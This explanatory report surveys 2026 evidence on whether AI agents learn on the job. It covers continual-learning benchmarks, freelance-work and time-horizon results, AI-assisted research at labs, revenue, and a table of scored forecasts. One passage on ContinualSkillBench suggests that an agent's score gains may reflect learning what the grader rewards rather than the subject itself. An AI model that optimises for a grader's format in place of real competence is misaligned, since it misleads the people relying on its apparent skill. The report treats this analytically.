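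After question 20, a database migration adds a column of updated prices to Electronics but leaves the old column in place, so an agent that relies on its memory gets a plausible wrong answer and no error message. The migration also renames one table, removes some of that table's rows, and deletes 30% of the timestamps for musical instruments.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.05 of a possible 40 points with its history and 8.20 without it. Its averages were therefore 0.551 and 0.205, and its normalised gain was

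(0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) ≈ 0.436, or 43.6%

This was the highest score on the task. A system's score alone doesn't show how much it gained from experience. With their full histories in context, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6 each earned about 15.0 points. Without those histories, Gemini earned 3.5 and Sonnet 6.5, so Gemini gained more from experience.

### Full context and memory systems

Across all six tasks, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%. The other five tasks cover software repairs, radio monitoring, patient survival, poker and sales forecasts. The table compares the paper's figures, with 95% intervals, with the *Continual Learning Bench* public leaderboard as of late November 2026. A notepad here means notes that the model updates after each step. The figures discussed below come from the paper unless the text mentions the leaderboard.

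| System | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.9% | $18 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 19.5% | $50 |
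| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 15.5% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | 8.1% | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 15.6% | $14 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 3.6% | $15 |

The paper concludes that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. The evidence is clearest for ACE, which cost over three times as much as full context with the same model and gained less than half as much. But Mem0, which retrieves stored memories, matched full context with GPT-5.4 in the paper and beat it on the leaderboard. The researchers ran each system without its history only once per task, so the intervals don't account for random variation in that run.

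Keeping the full history in context also has an advantage in these tests because the series are short, ranging from 12 sales forecasts to 120 hands of poker. The method works best while the history fits in the context window, and the freight assistant's history would soon be too long.

The newest model on the leaderboard is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. The leaderboard has no results for later models such as Claude Fable and GPT-6, so these gains can't show what the best agents could do at the end of the year.

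Memory can also make a system perform worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) over 120 hands without a history, but only 115 with a notepad. The opponent switched between three styles of play, so a note about one style could mislead the model about the next. But with a notepad, the same model forecast furniture sales better than any other system, earning 10.1 of 12 points, compared with 4.3 without one.

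A system can score much higher without becoming more skilled. In the radio task, an agent must map all the transmitters in a band, including those that are currently silent. Even a very capable agent can't know about the silent ones without a history. GPT-5.4 with full context raised its score from 19.8 to 46.2 out of 90, and much of that gain could come from keeping a list of transmitters. Such a list is useful, but it isn't the kind of improvement Patel saw in his editors.

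The failures are closer to what he described. In one sales run, the agent concluded that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next round of feedback, it concluded that it had underestimated demand for the same bed and forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580. It overreacted to each round and ignored what earlier years had shown about long-run demand. In the survival task, another agent gave identical estimates for 28 of 36 patient groups because the current study didn't record the relevant traits, although earlier studies had.

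*Continual Learning Bench* also splits each gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first item after the conditions change, when the agent has only older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the remaining items, after the agent has seen something of the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning, while GPT-5.4 with full context gained almost nothing from older experience. But the stability figures come from few items. In the database task, only question 21 comes straight after a change.

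### Professional work in five levels

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is much closer to office work. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels that an agent must pass in order. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes the team has missed, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the security of the result, and writes a notice for customers. Each level draws on the agent's earlier work. To pass, the agent must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items.

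The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and agent software. In one trial, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which category of requirement it had missed and could try once more. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 42.2% of levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second. In the second trial, it finished all five levels in 28 tasks. Feedback and a second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 combinations.

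None of these figures measures how much the agents gained from experience, because the exam has no control run without memory. The agents did all 120 tasks in a fixed order and kept their memories throughout. The paper notes that a matched run with memory reset before each task would isolate the value of experience from earlier tasks. The 5.3 points don't isolate that value, since an agent might pass on a second attempt by luck or by following the hint, without remembering anything for later.

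The scoring also makes the best result lower than the agent's pass rate on the levels it attempted, because if an agent fails a level, all later levels in that task count as failures. In the second trial, Opus 5 reached 378 levels and passed 286 of them, or 76%. An agent with a 76% chance of passing each level it reached would complete about 47% of the exam, even if it learned nothing.

Agents' pass rates rise at later levels. In the second trial, agents passed level 2 on a median of 55% of the tasks where they had passed level 1, and level 5 on 80% of the tasks where they had passed level 4. This could be a sign of learning, but it could also be a selection effect, because only the tasks that suited an agent best reached level 4. The paper acknowledges that the two effects are mixed together.

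The software around the model made a large difference. The agent program Hermes-Agent completed an average of 28.2% of levels in the second trial, compared with 16.8% for OpenClaw with the same six models. Newer models weren't always better. With Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 23.5%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 33.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30.7%.

### What helps an agent on its next task

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from writing skill files. The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks get harder and repeatedly call for related skills, and the agent receives feedback after each one. GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 did better with their experience than without it in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. The average improvement was 0.078 on a scale from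 0 to 1.

For GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7, the researchers also tested a version that kept its history and feedback but couldn't write skill files. In law, finance and healthcare, the average score was 0.469 with no history, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with skill files as well. Skill files tended to help when a task required an exact answer or a fixed procedure, such as filling in a customs form. History alone usually did better on open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter, where a skill file can make the agent too rigid.

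Some of the improvement may come from learning what the grader rewards. On healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.32 to 0.86, both with and without skill files. It could have learned more about the expected format than about medicine. That can be useful at work, where a clerk also has to learn how the finance director likes a report, but it doesn't show that the agent has become better at medicine.

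*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the later test the same and varies what the agent experiences beforehand. In one part, the agent asks up to 20 questions to work out the hidden explanation behind a strange story. Before some attempts, it sees the solutions to six other stories, along with its own guesses and scores. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 24.5 out of 100 without this experience and 37.1 with it, and was the only one of five models to improve clearly. Letting the models also read part of a model dialogue about the current story raised all five scores far more than experience of earlier stories did.

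In another part, the agent sees a worked computation and then has to repeat it on new inputs. Qwen solved 94% of 50 such tasks when it had seen the answer, an explanation and code, but 6% when it had seen the answer alone. The other six models scored 32 to 90 percentage points lower without the explanation and code. For the freight assistant, this suggests saving the method that produced a correct declaration as well as the finished form.

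The benchmark also has agents run a simulated vending business for a year. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended one version with a profit of $495, but its running balance averaged a loss of $10 over the year because it recovered late. The recovery looks like learning, but better conditions or luck could also explain it, and there was no run without experience to compare it with.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, did include such a run. They gave five agents series of three to five machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. In one condition the agent kept its session and files, and in the other it started afresh each time. As well as the final result, the researchers measured how quickly each agent found good solutions:

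U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

B is the time limit, and best(t) is the score of the best solution the agent has submitted by time t. With a 30-minute limit, an agent that submits a solution scoring 0.8 after 5 minutes and never improves on it has U = 0.8 × 25/30 ≈ 0.67. If it submits the same solution after 15 minutes, U is 0.4.

| Agent | Final score when starting afresh | Change in U with experience | Change in final score |
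|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better ones. The average advantage in the best score so far was 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit and 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from a faster or better start. For example, Kimi K3 produced its first working solution about 9 minutes sooner, perhaps because it could adapt files it already had. None of the agents kept an advantage once the researchers subtracted each run's first score and the time taken to reach it.

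An agent that reaches the same result in half the time costs a company less to run, but the speedup is weaker evidence that experience makes an agent capable of better work. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs, and a few short problems leave little time for lessons to build up.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of a memory matters. On a series of energy forecasts, each agent started every problem afresh but received "insight cards" that an agent had written about earlier problems. Some cards came from the same series and others from an unrelated one. Relevant cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution than unrelated cards did, but slowed their later search. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of card improved the final result by about the same amount compared with no cards. Without the unrelated cards as a control, this improvement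 would have looked like an effect of the relevant lessons.

AgentCL, another benchmark from 2026, controls more closely what successive tasks have in common. Qin and colleagues describe it as a test of memory, and of combining knowledge from different tasks, in coding, research and language reasoning. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) extends such testing to embodied agents, which attempt an advanced task either straight away or after practising on two related basic ones.

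### Comparisons with people

*Continual Learning Bench* had no human scores by late November 2026, though Snorkel AI, one of the organisations behind it, was working on them for some of the tasks. The clearest human comparisons come from games, where it is easier to test people and models under the same conditions.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* uses the number of actions a player needs, relative to a human baseline, to measure how efficiently the player learns. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out. According to R&D World, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

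ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes the amount of experience a model needs from the amount of computing it uses. Astra needed less experience than people did, which seriously challenges the view that models necessarily need much more. But each game is short and gives clear feedback, and Astra learned the rules within a single game. This doesn't show that it could retain a lesson through many sessions and summaries.

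Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether agents improve with practice at *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game. An agent plays the opening section ten times and can complete up to 21 objectives each time. Its score is the better of its last two attempts. The history of its play is too long for the context window, so the software summarises it, and the agent has to keep notes on any specifics it wants to remember. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little evidence of learning.

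By October the results had improved. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares the usual ten attempts with a separate run of two, in which the agent has to score well immediately. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with ten attempts than with two. Other leading models, which Epoch AI doesn't name, gained 2 or 3. In July the gains had been negative or indistinguishable from zero. Epoch AI also found that more capable models took better notes.

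Fifteen people took part in the human comparison, and the published results include 13 of them. Participants played through a text interface that gave them the same information as the agents, and they were paid $30 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. The best of them achieved all 21 objectives. GPT-6 Astra's average was above the median person's, and it occasionally matched the best.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent's high score reflects a large gain from experience. Epoch AI's page of work by Benjamin Ou reports that Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which lets a player avoid much of the game's planning around travel and fatigue. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned it to test a wider range of learning. That makes sense for a benchmark, although employers would usually value an employee's ability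 to find such a shortcut.

The software settings also affect the results. When Epoch AI had the software summarise the history at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of the context window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Each difference equals 2 or 3 objectives, as much as most of the reported learning gains. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, thought the set-up probably understated what agents could learn. It found that the agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. Epoch AI declined to make the agents reorganise their notes because it wants to test whether they do so unprompted.

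The human and AI learning scores aren't fully comparable. Epoch AI can start a fresh copy of a model that has never played the game, but it can't do that with a person, so it compared people's final attempts with their first two. People knew their early attempts wouldn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger, though Epoch AI saw no sign that they were holding back. Ten playthroughs take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours, or roughly one working week, whereas Patel compared models with people who had been in a job for six months.

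## What agents with frozen weights have achieved in paid work and research

If most office work depends on months of learning on the job, agents with frozen weights should stop becoming more useful fairly soon, however clever they get. By December 2026 there was strong evidence against this prediction for short, well-defined work, but much less evidence either way for long jobs.

### Freelance projects

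*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animations, floor plans, games and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken over 100 hours. An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional and hands in finished work. A project passes if a majority of three evaluators judge that the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The index is the percentage of projects that pass.

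In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects and would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents tested, about 46% of the work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, a mistake a freelancer can avoid without having worked with the client for six months. These failures support Greenblatt's view that other weaknesses usually limited the models of 2025 before lack of experience did.

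Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about two projects in five, up from one in forty. Anthropic lists 21.3% for its own Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the previous version.

So a good deal of paid work needs no learning on the job. But the index can't show how much such learning would add, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded the work where it would matter most: open-ended long-term roles, work that requires a team or conversations with the client, and work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also made sure each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project, and told the agents not to ask questions. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but they leave out most of what Patel's editors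 learned about his taste and his audience.

The freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork. Most of that experience was presumably of a trade, such as animation, which a model can learn in training before release. Experience of a particular client comes only from working for that client. If a company orders ten training videos from the same animator, the tenth should need fewer corrections than the first. The index has no such series of jobs, so it can't measure that improvement.

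Developers trained new models while the success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, so the rise is also no evidence that a fixed model improves with experience. Nothing suggests that Fable 5.1 would now score above 17.9%, however many projects it had worked on. But the new models may matter more to a customer than the lack of learning. A company that always used the best available agent would have seen its success rate rise about sixteenfold in a little over a year, although no agent had learned anything from working there.

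In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that unreliable computer use was one obstacle to deployment. Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, yet it fails almost three in five freelance projects. Something else must also be holding it back, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether it lacks experience, taste or ordinary skill.

### How long a task can agents handle?

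METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The researchers estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

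The latest doubling time is about 110 days, down from earlier estimates. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 135 days for the first part of 2025 and 210 days historically.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

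A 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days, long enough to learn something along the way, so agents must already be able to carry some lessons through a few days' work using only their context and notes. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, a little over five doublings away, which agents would reach in about 19 months at the current pace. Someone who spends six months on one task relies at the end on what they learned at the beginning. If frozen agents can't do the same, the trend should slow well before it reaches that length, but so far it has sped up.

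METR's time horizons still compare agents with newcomers, because the human contractors who did the tasks were more like new hires than established employees. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took these contractors eight hours or less.

Agents also do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved somewhat at designing tests. METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and rated those of a year ago "clearly below the bar". A new employee might also fail at first, then learn from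 colleagues what makes a test useful. METR's result doesn't show whether the models lack judgment or haven't yet learned what METR wants.

### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies probably use agents more heavily than any other employer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that when its staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but it clearly finds the agents valuable.

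These agents fail about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while the best public models fail that often on METR's checkable tasks only when the tasks reach 27 hours. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Patel would attribute it to things OpenAI's staff know about their own systems that nobody has written down. But real requests are also vaguer than test questions, and staff may do the easy tasks themselves or hand over the ones they are stuck on. OpenAI could test Patel's explanation by giving the same requests to skilled outside engineers. If the engineers failed as often as the agents, the agents most likely lack familiarity with OpenAI.

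The improvement since March is also hard to interpret because OpenAI changed its models during that time. If OpenAI trains new models on records of its researchers' work, as Cursor has done with programmers' sessions, some of the improvement may be a slow kind of learning on the job, which happens only when a new version is trained.

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that the company says its agents do three days' work for every day's work by its researchers.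 This ratio measures the amount of work done, and research could speed up by much less if people remain the bottleneck.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. In February, Amodei had estimated the speedup from coding models at 15% to 20%. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

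Even at the low end of that range, agents that don't learn on the job are helping with some of the most demanding office work. This work suits them unusually well because most of it is done in code and produces numbers that an agent can try to improve.

### What customers pay

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Quarterly growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Amodei told Patel in February that revenue had grown about tenfold a year since 2023, and guessed that this would slow somewhat during 2026. Another quarter of 47% growth would bring quarterly revenue to $25 billion, or $100 billion a year, ten times the rate at the start of 2026.

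Spending on this scale shows that customers find agents useful before the agents have learned their business. But it doesn't show whether customers are replacing workers or buying tools for them. Patel puts the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is 0.14% of that. This comparison understates the work done, since agents usually cost far less than people would for the same work. Even so, the gap is consistent with both Patel's claim that most jobs are out of agents' reach and Amodei's claim that companies take time to adopt new technology.

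### Months in the same job

The most direct evidence would come from an employer that kept one model in the same job for six months and compared its improvement with that of a person hired on the same day. Employers have little reason to run this experiment, because companies keep releasing better models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November.

Patel comes closest to being a long-term user who has published his results. By late 2026 an agent was helping his team with edits, but he still employed editors and didn't think a model could do their job. This is what we would expect if his argument is right, but he is only one employer, and his product is unusual.

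In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that in the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen relative to that of other workers, while employment of older workers had held steady or grown. The economists suggested that AI may replace what people learn from books more easily than what they learn through experience. This fits Patel's view, though employers often stop hiring beginners first for other reasons too. The data also predate the agents of 2026, which can do far more.

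### Scoring the predictions

In 2023 Amodei predicted that within three years, talking to an AI system for an hour would be hard to distinguish from talking to a well-educated person. Patel agreed in February 2026 that this had happened, but he had expected such a system to also automate much of white-collar work.

The table covers dated predictions from 2025 and early 2026, along with two about what would happen if progress stopped. It includes predictions about AI research and coding because they show how far forecasters expected models to get without learning on the job. One set, made by a METR researcher in January 2026, covers how good AI would be at software engineering by the end of that year. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published the following month, called those forecasts "much too conservative".

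| Prediction | Due | Verdict in early December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025: even odds that AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 | Open | Two years remain |
| Patel, June 2025: even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 | Open | Patel still couldn't use a model as his video editor in November |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025: even odds of the same | End of 2028 | Open | Two years remain |
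| Patel, June 2025: under a quarter of white-collar employment disappears if progress stops | None | Untestable | Progress did not stop |
| Bricken, 2025: white-collar work automated within five years even if progress stops | About 2030 | Untestable | Progress did not stop |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Met in part | Amodei says it happened at Anthropic and some other companies, but not everywhere |
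| OpenAI, autumn 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met | By OpenAI's own definition and measurements |
| Lambert, 2025: better management of a user's context | 2026 | Met | Automatic summaries, notes and skill files are now common, though "better" is a low bar |
| Lambert, 2025: in-context learning that feels like rapid adaptation | 2027 | Open | GPT-6 Astra learns short games quickly, but months of work are a harder test |
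| Karpathy, October 2025: AGI is a decade away | About 2035 | Open | An earlier arrival would refute it |
| Patel, December 2025: companies release something they call continual learning | 2026 | Open | Cursor's frequent updates come close, but it calls them real-time RL; a few weeks remain |
| Patel, December 2025: significant progress on continual learning and hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, without full automation of knowledge work | 2030 | Open | The revenue part is on course |
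| Patel, December 2025: human-level continual learning after 5 to 10 more years | About 2031 to 2036 | Open | Patel has since shortened his forecast for expert-level AI to 2030 or earlier |
| Douglas, by January 2026: continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 | Missed, barring a surprise in December | Google Research still called deployed models largely static in October |
| METR researcher, January 2026: limits on software engineering ability | End of 2026 | Missed, too cautious | The forecaster said so within weeks |
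| Greenblatt, for 2026: AI speeds up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times | End of 2026 | Probably missed, too cautious | METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies more than 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, repeated by Amodei in February 2026: AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can use the same digital tools as people | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open | Models have solved famous problems in mathematics, but the best one fails most freelance projects |
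| Amodei, February 2026: a "good chance" of solving continual learning | 2027 to early 2028 | Open | No number attached, so a failure wouldn't refute it |
| Amodei, February 2026: about even odds of an AI video editor as good as a person after six months | 2027 to early 2029 | Open | Patel's November verdict came before the period began |

Most of the predictions about learning on the job are still open, and several were made at only even odds, so a single outcome will be weak evidence of the forecaster's judgment. Testing the two predictions about what would happen if AI progress halted would have required companies to keep using mid-2025 models for years while reorganising their work around them, but companies moved to better models. Any jobs that AI has replaced since then may have depended on those newer models, so the losses so far can't show whether Patel or Bricken was right.

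The METR researcher, and probably Greenblatt, expected too little from models that don't learn on the job, while Douglas expected faster progress on that kind of learning than occurred. Three forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, but other evidence from 2026 is consistent with one. Scores on freelance projects rose sixteenfold, while tests of learning from practice, such as Epoch AI's board game, had only begun to show clear gains by October.
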